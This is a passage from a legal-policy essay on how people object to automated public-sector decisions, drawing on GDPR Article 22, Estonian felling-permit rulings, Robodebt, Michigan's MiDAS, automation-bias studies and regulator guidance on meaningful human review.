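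In another respect, Article 22C is vaguer than section 14 of the Data Protection Act 2018, which it replaced. Section 14 applied to automated decisions that the law required or authorised. The authority had to notify the person in writing, and the person then had one month to ask it to reconsider or to take a new decision that was not solely automated. Article 22C sets no deadline for objecting and does not guarantee a new decision. An authority could comply by having an official read the objection and leave the original decision in place, although it would have to show that people really could contest the decision.

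Under Article 22D, the Secretary of State can make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement. This power may matter more than the list of rights. If regulations declared that a brief check by an official was enough for some kind of benefit decision, those decisions would no longer count as solely automated. Claimants would then lose the Article 22C safeguards for those decisions, though they would keep any appeal that benefit law gives them.

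Illness is a common reason for objecting, so objections often contain health data. If Liis's hospital dates are entered in a field in the software, the authority is processing health data automatically. The GDPR permits this for solely automated decisions only on narrow grounds, such as a substantial public interest with a basis in law, and France prohibits it in fully automated administrative decisions. Sending her letter to an official is therefore often legally simpler, as well as a better way to judge it.

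### The rules side by side

The table gives the general rules, to which special statutes make many exceptions.

| Device | Who can object | By when | Are reasons necessary? | Is the decision suspended? | Discretionary decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German tax-return field | The taxpayer | On filing the return | Some information or a question | No decision exists yet | Only where the tax code allows it |
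| German section 24(1) | A party to the case | Before the decision | A relevant fact | No decision exists yet | Excluded by section 35a, unless a special federal law allows them |
| GDPR, Article 22 | The person whose data the authority uses | No deadline | No | No | Left to the authorising law |
| Finnish review | The person concerned | Usually 30 days | Yes | Usually, but often not for taxes and benefits | Only if an official has considered the individual points |
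| French challenge | Anyone with a sufficient interest | Usually two months | No set form | No | Allowed under criteria fixed in advance |
| UK, Article 22C | The person whose data the authority uses | No deadline | No | No | Not excluded |

The rules on who can object matter most to neighbours and companies, because Article 22 and its British counterpart may give them no rights. A neighbour could challenge an automated building permit under French law, and a company could use the field in the German tax return.

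Suspending payment makes a late objection more like an early one. If Petra objects to her notice, she still has to pay the disputed €900 on time unless the tax office suspends payment. She can ask for this in a second request, though she may not yet have found her receipts by then. The office should agree if there are serious doubts that the assessment is lawful or if paying would cause her undue hardship. If she had used the field in June, the tax office could not have demanded the €900 until an official had looked at it.

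But suspension only helps people when the authority is taking something from them. If a court or an official suspended the refusal of Camille's grant, she would still not have the €600. She needs a quick answer. The GDPR's one-month deadline helps with that, whereas under the French rule the town can defeat her challenge by leaving it unread for two months.

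## What it means when nobody objects

If Petra leaves the field on her tax return empty, or Anu never answers the town's letter, the software finishes the case. People who defend this arrangement treat the silence either as evidence that the decision is right, since people who lose money by mistake can be expected to complain, or as consent. On the second view, it is fair to hold Anu to the result because she could have asked for an official and didn't.

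When nobody objects, the silence can be read as consent or as evidence that the decision is right. These differ because people can accept a decision they know is wrong, as when somebody notices a €3 error in a bill and pays anyway. But both readings depend on much the same facts. The authority must have told everyone affected, and they must have understood what it intended and that they could object. They must also have been able to object in time without unreasonable trouble, and have thought it worth doing. The software records the same empty field whether or not these conditions are met.

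### The felling permits in Päraküla

A forest owner in Estonia who wants to cut trees sends the Environmental Board a forest notification, and the Board permits the felling by registering it. In May 2021 the Board registered ten notifications for 8.5 hectares of forest, 4.4 of them to be clear-cut, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Päraküla selts MTÜ vs. Environmental Board*. (ERR News' *Estonia's top court* reports four disputed permits, all for clear-cutting near the village of Päraküla.) The land lay in a core area of the green network, the natural and semi-natural habitats that planners mark out to preserve ecosystems and offset the effects of settlement and business.

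An expert system issued the permits. According to Pilving in *Requirements for electronic procedures in the recent case law*, the Board issued tens of thousands of permits a year this way and could issue one within seconds of receiving the notification. The municipality had set no specific conditions for protecting this part of the network, so the Board had broad discretion. But nobody had programmed the system to take the network into account.

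The applicants had no reason to object, because they got what they had asked for. Päraküla selts, a local environmental association, did have a reason. It said that the forest was home to 20 endangered bird species. But the Board had not told the public about the notifications before it issued the permits, and an association can hardly object to a process that takes only a few seconds.

Päraküla selts went to court and lost in the first two instances, but on 28 September 2023 the Supreme Court declared the permits unlawful in case 3-21-979. According to the court's summary in *Riigikohtu praktika ülevaade* (2023), the Board must check whether the green network will survive, keep working and stay connected if it allows the felling, taking other effects into account. If the municipality's plan does not cover the habitats there well enough, the Board must still consider them.

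The court also held that an authority is responsible for the lawfulness of the decisions its information system makes. The authority must ensure that the data are correct, complete and up to date, and that the system follows every applicable legal rule. If the available technology cannot do this, a human must take part in the decision, ERR News reports.

That duty does not depend on an objection. The Board would have had to consider the network even if everybody in Päraküla had known about the felling and kept quiet. In Pilving's summary of the position, standard discretionary decisions can be automated, but complex or atypical ones are left to an official.

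The missing notice was a separate fault. The Board must inform the public before it registers the notification, unless it can completely rule out that this felling and others would together endanger the network. It doesn't have to write to anybody; an entry in the information system is enough, followed by a week or ten days for comments. The Board can therefore no longer issue a permit in seconds in these cases.

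The association did not win on every point. The court rejected its argument that the Board should have assessed the effect on the climate, because felling one piece of forest obviously cannot make Estonia miss its climate targets. The court also said that the judgment did not justify a general halt to felling in the green network.

### Telling people afterwards, or in a register

The Environmental Board and the Ministry of Climate thought an amendment to the Forest Act had solved the problem of notice. Since 1 July 2024, owners have had to wait ten days after receiving a permit before felling. *Raielubade andmise vaidlused kohtupraktikas 2024. aastal* (Vaarmari and Palts, 2024) reports that the Supreme Court rejected this view in June 2024, before the amendment took effect. The procedure act requires authorities to involve third parties before the decision, and the Board must make reasonable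 efforts to do so.

A neighbour who objects only during the ten days has to contest a permit that is already in force. She probably also has to ask a court to suspend it, because winning after the trees have been cut down would do her little good.

The June 2024 case also shows how a neighbour's silence can leave their interests unconsidered. The claimant feared that the felling would remove the trees between their property and a planned mine, and let noise and dust through. The court said that the Board does not normally have to investigate such effects on its own initiative, even in the green network. It must weigh the interests of an adjoining owner who proves that the felling would create an environmental hazard on their land, but an owner who has never heard of the notification has no chance to prove this. The Board had broken the law by not hearing the claimant, but the permit stood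 because the noise would have stayed below the legal limit and a hearing could not have changed the result.

An earlier dispute was about whether an entry in a public register counts as notifying people. On 16 December 2021 the Board permitted clear-cutting on two hectares in the municipality of Elva. The association Päästame Eesti Metsad went to court on 21 January 2022, 36 days later, although the usual limit is 30 days. Riigikohus (2022) held that this period had not started when the permit appeared in the forest register, so the association only had to show that it had not delayed unreasonably after learning of the permit.

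The court reasoned that the Board issues hundreds of permits a day and that the register was a poor tool for finding those that concern, for example, a protected area. A separate data service allowed large searches but sent no alerts, so an association that wanted alerts would have had to build its own software, which the court thought was too much to ask. It accepted that forest owners also need to know when they can safely start felling. The court said Parliament could have the thirty days start when a permit is published in the register, but should then also make the information easier to access.

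I think silence should also be judged by whether the people affected could reasonably have found what the authority published. If they could not, the absence of objections shows very little.

Even an applicant may not know the fact that decides the application. In 2019 the Environmental Board recorded a goshawk habitat on private land without informing the owner, according to Riigikohus' *Riik peab kaitsealuse liigi elupaiga leiust maaomanikke teavitama* (2023). The owner applied to fell some of the forest in 2020, and the Board refused because of the goshawk. The court upheld the refusal but emphasised that the authorities must tell owners about such finds. Software checking the application would have found a habitat entry that nobody had disputed in a year, but the owner had not known about the entry.

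### Robodebt and the burden of correcting a guess

Australia's Department of Human Services sent people letters under the Robodebt scheme, which it used from 2015 to reclaim overpaid benefits going back to the 2010–11 financial year. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), the scheme relied heavily on "income averaging". The department took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported while on benefits.

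Suppose Ruby earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of a year, A$26,000 in all, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights, correctly reporting that she earned nothing. Averaging her income over the year gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those 13. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100, the software calculates that the department overpaid her by A$450 each fortnight, or A$5,850 in total, even though she owes nothing.

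In the scheme's most automated phase, that figure stood unless Ruby disproved it. She would have needed payslips or bank statements that might be six years old, and the employer might no longer have existed. She might also have thought there was nothing to correct. If the department's website showed her income for the year as A$26,000, that total was right, and she could easily have confirmed it without realising how the software would use it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigated complaints about the scheme in 2017, found that the early letters were unclear and left out the number of the scheme's dedicated helpline.

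Some people could not respond because of disadvantage, disability or distress, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The department was supposed to give people marked as vulnerable extra help or keep them out of the scheme, but it applied the markers inconsistently and they often lapsed. It therefore sometimes treated the people least able to object like anyone else who had not replied.

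The Australian Senate inquiry report *Accountability and justice* estimated that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. (The *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims higher, at more than 500,000.) Some of these people paid, which could easily be mistaken for agreement. The collectors had an incentive to mention every enforcement measure available to the government, and a person may well pay a debt she doesn't owe because she fears the consequences of refusing.

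In November 2019 the Federal Court, with the government's agreement, declared one such debt, Deanna Amato's, invalid. Benefits depended by law on what a person earned each fortnight, and a yearly average did not prove that. The same month, the government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income. In 2020 it settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme.

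These debts were unlawful because the evidence was inadequate, but some people probably had been overpaid. Since the government cancelled the debts instead of recalculating them, nobody knows how many. The department said in early 2017 that roughly one in five people who had received a letter owed nothing after explaining their circumstances. That figure covers only people who replied, so it gives no error rate for those who didn't, in whose cases the software's average went unchallenged.

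Objecting did not stop the scheme either. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal rejected income averaging in numerous cases, but the department treated each successful objection as settling only that case and kept using the method. Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission, called averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology" in the preface reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Claimants and tribunal members had been telling the department much the same for years.

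### MiDAS and silence as a sign of guilt

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which could infer fraud from an unanswered questionnaire. The system compared claimants' reports with other records, such as those from employers, and sent a questionnaire when the two did not match. According to the claimants' account, summarised by a federal appeals court in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a person had ten days to answer, and if she didn't, the system could find by itself that she had committed fraud.

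The agency often put the questionnaires in claimants' online accounts. People who had found work a year earlier had no reason to keep logging in, so many learned of the accusation when the state began taking money from their wages or tax refunds. By then the thirty-day appeal period had usually passed. Besides repaying the disputed amount, they owed a penalty of four times that amount, plus interest. For a supposed overpayment of $1,000, the total was $5,000 before interest.

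Fraud requires intent, and silence doesn't prove it. Even a claimant who had read the questionnaire and ignored it might have been careless, ashamed, or sure that the agency would notice its own mistake. The software had also averaged some people's earnings over a quarter, much as Robodebt did over a year, so it had sometimes created the mismatch that claimants were asked to explain.

The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. Software alone had made 40,195 of them, and 85 per cent of those were wrong, which is about 34,000. Where staff had taken some part, 44 per cent of 22,589 findings were wrong. A finding counted as wrong if there had been no fraud, so some of these claimants may still have owed a smaller sum. Even so, an agency that had read its unanswered questionnaires as admissions would have been mistaken far more often than not. (The second figure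 also says something about the value of having an official involved, the subject of the next section.)

Michigan changed its law so that a discrepancy found by a computer alone can no longer support a finding of fraud. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the state's Supreme Court held 4–3 that claimants could seek damages from the state for taking their money without due process, and the state agreed to settle the case for $20 million.

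### Who contests decisions and who doesn't

Objection rates are hard to compare because they rarely have the same denominator. In the early years of Britain's Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, claimants appealed to a tribunal against roughly one in ten decisions, according to government statistics. Tribunals overturned about half of the decisions appealed. But the total number of decisions includes awards that claimants were happy with, so the appeal rate among dissatisfied claimants must have been higher. Claimants also had to ask the department to reconsider before they could appeal, and some gave up at that stage.

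The available figures allow only a very rough estimate of how often Estonian felling permits are contested in court. Vaarmari and Palts, in their review for Päästame Eesti Metsad, mention an earlier study by the same legal centre that covered 107 court rulings between January 2020 and January 2024. If "tens of thousands" of permits a year means at least 20,000, the Board issued 80,000 or more in that time, or about 750 for every ruling. This is not a true contest rate, because one lawsuit can lead to several rulings and cover several permits, but it suggests that courts saw only a tiny share of the permits.

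Few people could bring these cases. An environmental association can contest a permit on environmental grounds, but an individual cannot sue to defend the public interest, and a municipality's right to sue is limited. The Board once argued that an ordinary resident could not challenge the clear-cutting of a forest park inside a settlement because the permit belonged to somebody else. The Supreme Court disagreed, according to RASK, the law firm that represented the resident. Before that ruling, the Board might have told anyone who asked that objecting was pointless.

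In *The Appeal of Internal Review* (2003), Dave Cowan and Simon Halliday studied why people do not object. They interviewed people whom two English councils had refused help with homelessness, most of whom had not asked for a review. Some did not know they could, although the refusal letter said so. Others were exhausted, or did not believe the council would change its mind. Some thought the official had merely applied the rules, so there was nothing to argue about. Liis might have concluded the same from her notice.

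Sometimes people do try to reach the authority, but the software blocks them. Pilving describes the case of a Mr Tammer, who wanted to renew his weapons permit through the Estonian police's website. Because of long waiting lists, he could not get the required psychiatrist's certificate in time. The site did not accept applications without one, so the system recorded no application. The Supreme Court excused the delay because authorities must accept incomplete applications and set a deadline for the missing documents. The majority did not consider the website itself unlawful, but according to a dissenting opinion, such sites should accept incomplete applications and help people complete them.

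The amount at stake also affects whether people object. A person who would have to spend three hours finding old payslips may reasonably let €48 go. If she has decided that objecting isn't worth it, her silence is a kind of acceptance, but of the loss rather than the authority's reasoning. If 10,000 people each leave a wrongful €48 unchallenged, the authority keeps €480,000 that it had no right to.

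### How many errors remain

Suppose an authority's software makes 10,000 decisions and 3 per cent of them, or 300, are wrong, each to the disadvantage of the person concerned. If 20 per cent of those 300 people object, officials review 60 of the errors. If they correct 80 per cent of these, 48 people get the right decision and 252 errors remain.

As a formula, with N decisions, an error rate e, a share o of wrongly treated people who object and a share r of their cases that review corrects:

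errors remaining = N × e × (1 − o × r)

The invented figures for e and r stay the same in this table, and only the objection rate changes.

| Share of the 300 who object | Objections | Errors corrected | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15 | 12 | 288 |
| 20% | 60 | 48 | 252 |
| 50% | 150 | 120 | 180 |
| 80% | 240 | 192 | 108 |
| 100% | 300 | 240 | 60 |

Better letters and easier forms can therefore help a great deal, but most authorities would struggle to persuade even half of the people affected to object. Fixing the program may be easier. If the authority halves the error rate to 1.5 per cent and changes nothing else, 126 errors remain. To get the same result from objections alone, it would need to raise the objection rate from 20 per cent to more than 72 per cent.

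With the same numbers, silence is weak evidence that a decision is correct. Suppose that 1 per cent of the 9,700 people with correct decisions, or 97, also object. Then 9,603 people with correct decisions and 240 with wrong ones stay silent. The probability that a given decision is wrong is 3 per cent before anyone has had a chance to object. Once the person has stayed silent, it is 240 out of 9,843, or about 2.4 per cent. If 80 per cent of people with wrong decisions objected, it would fall to 0.6 per cent, and silence would be fairly good evidence.

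An authority cannot tell from its complaints which of these situations it is in. If 20 per cent of wrongly treated people object, it receives 157 objections and upholds 48, or 31 per cent. If it writes worse letters and only 5 per cent of these people object, it receives 112 objections and upholds 12, or 11 per cent. Anyone looking at the complaint statistics would conclude that the software had improved, but 36 more people would be living with a wrong decision. To find out how many errors go unchallenged, officials would have to check a random sample of cases in which nobody objected. In a sample of 400, they should find about ten errors.

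The remaining errors are also unlikely to be spread evenly. Suppose 100 of the 300 wrong decisions affect people who are ill or do not read the language well, and 5 of them object, while 55 of the other 200 people do. The overall objection rate is still 20 per cent, but 96 per cent of the errors in the first group remain, compared with 78 per cent in the second.

Finland made the right to ask for a review a condition of automation, so it relies on citizens to find the authority's mistakes. Riikka Koulu and Terhi Esko of the University of Helsinki read every statement submitted while Finland was drafting its general law on automated decisions, to see how the drafters had thought about the people affected. India Education Diary's *University of Helsinki* describes individuals as the quality controllers of digital administration, but Esko says in the article that citizens' views were "conspicuously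 absent".

### When the applicant gets everything

If a parent applies for a €600 grant and the software pays it in full, her silence is poor evidence that the decision is correct, because somebody who was overpaid has a reason to keep quiet. But she also has little to object to, like a taxpayer whose refund claim is accepted in full.

The reply is sound for the applicant unless the software overpays her. If it pays €600 when it should have paid €400, the authority may want €200 back years later, when she has spent it. Robodebt was supposed to recover such overpayments from people who had accepted the money without objecting. An authority that relies on a parent's silence when it pays her should perhaps be slower to reclaim the money when the mistake was its own.

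The reply doesn't cover anybody else. In Päraküla the software granted the notifications in full, and every applicant was presumably content. Their silence didn't show that the association or the neighbours agreed, and the Board had asked neither. A favourable decision can harm somebody else, as with the extension that would have blocked a neighbour's light. For a forest, that depends on what surrounds it and what lives there, and the Board's program wasn't written to check either.

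## What the official must do after an objection

When somebody objects, an official usually takes over the case, but that may change very little. Staff involvement was a poor safeguard at Michigan's unemployment agency, where 44 per cent of fraud findings were wrong even when staff had taken part.

An objection makes the outcome semi-automated in substance only if the official actually decides the disputed point. To do so, the official needs authority to depart from the software's result, access to the facts and rules behind it, and enough time. The official must also consider the objection and give reasons that respond to it. A signature on the decision does not show that any of this happened.

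### What the regulators ask for

The European guidelines on Article 22, as quoted by Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), require the reviewer to have "the appropriate authority and capability to change the decision". The reviewer should also thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything new the person has supplied.

The British regulator's drafts on automated decision-making (ADM) are more detailed. ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) separates "human involvement", which comes before a decision, from "human intervention", a review that the person requests afterwards. If Liis, the taxpayer who fell ill, dealt with a British tax board, an official considering her letter before the board charged her interest would be human involvement, while a review she requested after the notice arrived would be human intervention.

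Under the draft, the official should in both situations understand the system, take account of the relevant data and have discretion to change the result. If he reviews the decision afterwards, he should also have the original facts the software used and consider any evidence Liis adds. The authority should record how he reviewed the decision. Spot checks cannot replace this review, because Liis must be able to start it herself.

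The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, concentrated on officials who take part before a decision. Its consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), says the advice is also relevant to reviews after a decision but was not written for them. Some commenters asked about such reviews, according to the authority's *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025). The final guidance, published in July 2025, requires manageable workloads and genuine authority to override the software, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025).

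The Dutch text covers working conditions more fully than the British one, including how many cases officials must finish each day and whether they suffer for disagreeing with the software. It sets no minimum time for an intervention because the time needed depends on the decision, but it says that less time makes the intervention less meaningful.

The two regulators also treat simple rules differently. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) suggests that a system may not be making a decision if it only applies a simple rule that a person has set. Its example is a business that decides in advance which payment cards to accept. A British authority with something like the late-tax table might argue that its software makes no decisions, so nobody has a data protection right to a review.

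That would be a bad result for Liis, because her hospital stay is just as relevant under a simple rule as under a complicated one. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the draft, which counts determining a tax liability as a legal effect and says that designing a system is not meaningful involvement in its decisions. The Dutch guidance covers rule-based programs and says that meaningful intervention is generally easy to organise for them. In the EU, the argument would be even weaker after SCHUFA, in which the Court of Justice treated the result of a calculation as a decision.

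Neither regulator quite says that the official's reasons must answer the objection. The Dutch regulator wants officials to be able to justify accepting or rejecting the software's result, and the British regulator wants a record, but an authority could do both without telling Liis what it made of her hospital stay. The duty to answer the objection has to come from administrative law, such as Estonia's rule on the reasons for discretionary decisions.

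None of this guidance has the force of a statute. The British text of 31 March 2026 was a consultation draft meant to inform a later statutory code, according to ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

### Two reviews of the same letter

Liis paid her tax 24 days late and was in hospital for 19 of those days. The table sets the proposed interest at the full €48 because she had also paid late the year before. Suppose an official opens her case, checks both dates and the earlier late payment, and runs the table again. The software returns €48 again because none of the facts it uses has changed, and he confirms the result.

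Everything in the official's file is correct, but he has not decided whether the hospital stay makes a difference. This is again a failure to exercise discretion, although the decision now carries an official's name.

A second official asks Liis for a document confirming the dates. He notes that she could have paid before she went into hospital, but that illness explains most of the delay. He considers all three options and charges half.

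| In the file | The table run again | The objection decided |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Due date, payment date, last year's late payment | The same facts, plus the hospital dates and proof of them |
| Liis's letter | Attached and marked as read | Summarised, with a finding on whether it is true |
| Options considered | Full interest | Full, half or no interest |
| Result | €48 | €24 |
| Reasons given to Liis | Rule 4 applies | Illness explains most of the delay, but not why she missed the due date |

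The second official could also have decided on €48. If Liis had paid her other bills by phone from the hospital, he might reasonably have concluded that she could have paid the tax too. A different official might have waived the whole amount out of sympathy and written nothing down. Liis would be content, but the next patient who asked for the same treatment could not show that Liis had received it.

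Sometimes it is enough to run the table again. If Liis had written that she paid on 15 March, not 25 March, the official could check the bank record, correct the date and let the software recalculate the interest, which would be €28 for 14 days. He would have decided the disputed fact, and he doesn't need to do the multiplication himself.

Even this requires software that lets the official change the date. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives the example of a manager who receives an alert about an underperforming employee and sees at once that it concerns the wrong person, but has not been shown how to correct the system.

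### Officials who could disagree but don't

Polish employment offices used software to sort unemployed people into profiles. Staff could change a profile, but their handbook said that the system recorded every change. According to one adviser, a trainer who had helped design the tool warned staff not to correct profiles because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. Staff changed fewer than one profile in a hundred, according to *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015).

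A tax office can produce the same effect without threatening anybody. If confirming €48 takes one click and reducing it takes a paragraph of justification, a busy official has a good reason to confirm. The office could ask for a short justification in both cases. It would still need to check the quality of the reviews, though the Dutch regulator admits that monitoring officials may make them less willing to question the software.

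People tend to hold on to the first figure they see, so an official who sees €48 before reading about the hospital may treat the letter as a request for a discount. The Dutch guidance suggests asking officials to decide some cases before they see the software's answer, a technique psychologists call cognitive forcing.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested the technique in *To Trust or to Think* by asking 199 people to choose ingredients that would reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. Designs that made people think before they accepted the AI's suggestion reduced overreliance more than simply explaining the suggestion did, but people liked those designs least. The technique is convenient to use for objections, because the screen can show the person's letter first and hide the draft decision until the official has recorded a view.

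Someone has to arrange all this deliberately. In *Automated, Administrative Decision-making and Good Administration*, Røhl (2022) drew on interviews with Danish policymakers and practitioners. He found that automation can both support and undermine good administration, but that the support, apparently unlike the harm, seldom comes about by itself.

### Experiments on following the machine's advice

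Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, is the usual explanation for weak reviews. The Dutch guidance cites a British study in which London police officers believed matches from live facial recognition about three times as often as was justified.

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605 and 904 participants in the first two and 1,345 civil servants in the third. Participants made a decision about teachers' contracts. They saw a score that predicted each teacher's performance, along with other evidence that could contradict it. Some were told that the score came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert.

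Participants did not follow the algorithm significantly more than the expert in any of the three studies. This is evidence against the idea that people defer more to machines than to experts. It doesn't show that officials scrutinise advice well, because people could defer too much to both.

In the second study, participants were more likely to follow a score that fitted an ethnic stereotype, whether a machine or an expert had produced it. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. The civil servants in the third study did not show it. They took part soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, and may have been unusually alert to discrimination.

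Dutch police officers were selective in another way. In *Just Like I Thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave them recommendations from a mock predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed the recommendations that matched their own professional judgement, and explanations did not increase their trust. If tax officials behave similarly, an official who thinks that late payers always have an excuse will readily accept the €48 on the screen, and Liis's letter may not help her much.

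Advice can also change what people care about. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, asked 2,140 members of the public to make simulated decisions about government loans or about detention before trial. Seeing a risk score made participants in the loan task more cautious, which reduced the aid they granted by 8.3 per cent. In the detention task, the change in how people weighed risk increased the racial disparity by 1.9 per cent. A tax board that labels Liis a repeat late payer may likewise make her official care more about punctuality.

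*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether human supervisors filter out bad AI advice. About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair. The study covered private-sector decisions, but there is no obvious reason to expect better results in a benefit office.

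Evidence from a field experiment in the United States is more favourable to human decision-makers. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomised whether a judge saw a risk assessment before deciding on bail. Seeing the assessment did not significantly improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions. The software's recommendations alone were generally worse than the judge's decisions, whether or not the judge saw the assessment.

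The most encouraging evidence for reviews comes from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports to investigate with the help of a risk score. A technical fault caused the system to display some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. Staff had other information about the family, including what the caller had told them. An official who has only the three facts the software used would be much less likely to spot a mistake.

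### Does a right to review excuse a bad system?

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents that call for people to supervise government algorithms. He argues that most research shows people cannot reliably do this, so the policies give a false sense of security. Lawmakers permit a faulty system because an official will be watching it, and when it harms somebody, the vendor and the agency can blame the official.

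Respondents to the Dutch consultation similarly warned that an assessor can lend legitimacy to a system while making it less accountable, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making*.

Green would allow some government algorithms but would not leave decisions to software alone. Before an agency uses an algorithm, he wants it to justify in writing why the algorithm suits the decision, give evidence that the proposed oversight works, and obtain public review and approval. For late tax, the ministry would have to show that officials change the result when they should, whereas so far it has mostly argued that an official will be available.

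Defenders of the switch to an official can answer that reviewing a case after an objection differs from routine approval. An official who approves 200 drafts a day does not know which ones are wrong, and since most are right, the search soon becomes tedious. In her letter, Liis picks out one case and tells the official where to look. She also supplies a fact the software never had, and such facts seem to be what helped the hotline staff.

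Green's argument is about human judgement at the moment an algorithm produces its output, such as when a judge considers a recommendation to release a defendant. It does not cover a review requested after the decision. The Estonian hearing is closer to the situation Green describes, because the official takes over before the authority decides and may already have the software's draft.

The answer is plausible, but none of the experiments described here tests it. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's participants had evidence that could cast doubt on the score, which is the nearest equivalent to an objection. But the experiments compared a machine's advice with an expert's, not the same case with and without an objection from the person affected.

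Researchers could set up a proper test without much difficulty by giving tax officials a set of draft decisions, some of them wrong, and attaching objections to a random half. Some of the objections would have to be unfounded. If officials corrected more errors but also gave way to more unfounded objections, receiving objections would have made them more lenient, but not necessarily more careful.

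Even excellent reviews would not fully answer Green's argument. The tribunal reviews under Robodebt greatly helped the people who obtained them, but they did nothing for people who paid without objecting, and the department could still point to the right of appeal.

The ICO advises organisations to analyse the outcomes of their reviews, because frequent changes may mean that the system has a fault. For example, if officials reduce the interest for most people who mention a hospital, the tax board's table may be faulty.

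### How often reviews change the decision

Published reversal rates rarely separate decisions made by software from those made by officials. The figures below come from very different procedures, so their order does not show which authority was best.

| Case | Who made the original finding | What led to the review | Changed or found wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan fraud findings, 2013–15 | Software alone | The agency's later review of its findings | 85% |
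| German tax objections, early 2020s | Software and officials, counted together | An objection | About two thirds of those settled |
| British disability benefit appeals, early years | Officials | An appeal to a tribunal | About half |
| Robodebt letters, early 2017 | Software | The person's reply to the letter | About one in five owed nothing |

The German figure, from the finance ministry's yearly statistics, is less alarming than it looks, because many of those taxpayers supplied a receipt, or even the tax return itself, only when they objected. The original assessments may have been right on the information available at the time. Petra's would be such a case if she left the field on her return empty and sent proof of her travel costs afterwards. The Michigan figure is closer to an error rate than to a success rate for objections, because the agency reviewed its findings whether or not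 people had complained.

A reversal rate is also a poor measure of how good the reviews are. Suppose 100 late payers object and 40 of them are right. In one office, officials read every letter, uphold 36 of the justified objections and wrongly accept 2 others. In another, officials automatically waive the interest for anyone who attaches a doctor's certificate, which helps 18 people with a justified objection and 20 without one. Both offices change 38 per cent of the decisions, but the second fails to uphold 22 justified objections, compared with 4 in the first.

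Somebody has to look at the cases to tell these offices apart. A second official could decide a sample again without seeing the first result. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests planting cases with deliberate errors to see whether officials catch them. In a late-tax case, the board could put a hospital letter in an invented file and read the official's reasons. An official who had only run the table again would write that rule 4 applies.

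## Whether current AI can deal with the objection itself

An official who opens Liis's letter and only runs the table again does only what the software could do alone. A language model could at least read the letter. If it could also ask for the hospital certificate, weigh the illness and write proper reasons, the authority might question whether it still needs to pay an official to do this work.

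Pilving and Mikiver gave several grounds in 2020 for keeping an official, and better software would remove only some of them.

### Which grounds depend on the technology

Pilving and Mikiver give a broken leg as an example of a fact that nobody foresaw. A program with years of records may correctly predict that a man will do his weekly workout, until the week he breaks his leg. An authority would learn about the leg at a hearing, but Pilving and Mikiver thought the software of the time could only imitate such a conversation. They limited this claim to the AI of their day and declined to predict what later technology could do, so evidence about newer models is directly relevant to whether the claim still holds.

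Pilving and Mikiver also give reasons that don't depend on how good the software is. They value the hearing because it respects the dignity of the person concerned, and they want an authority that can answer for its decision.

It is harder to tell whether their claim that a machine does not understand the law applies only to current AI. They assume that people are conscious and understand sentences, whereas a machine only finds statistical patterns in them, and they say that the number of mistakes is not the main question. No test result could count against this view if it is taken literally. But they also say that humans must bear the weight of complex decisions "at least until stronger artificial intelligence is developed", which leaves open whether a machine could ever understand the law.

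Two American scholars, Coglianese and Lehr, suggested that machine learning without a hearing could sometimes be more accurate on average than officials who hold one. Pilving and Mikiver reply that a person who falls within the margin of error can still demand a lawful decision in their own case. That is true, but officials have a margin of error too. The reply shows that people need a way to get mistakes corrected, but not that a human has to correct them.

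| Ground for having an official | Does it depend on the technology? | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Software cannot read a free-text statement | Yes | A model that reads reliably |
| Software cannot spot or investigate an unforeseen fact | Yes | A model that does both |
| Software cannot apply an open standard | Mostly | A model that weighs rules against circumstances |
| Software cannot give its real reasons | Partly | Evidence that its explanations match what produced the result |
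| Somebody must answer for the decision | No | A law that settles who answers |
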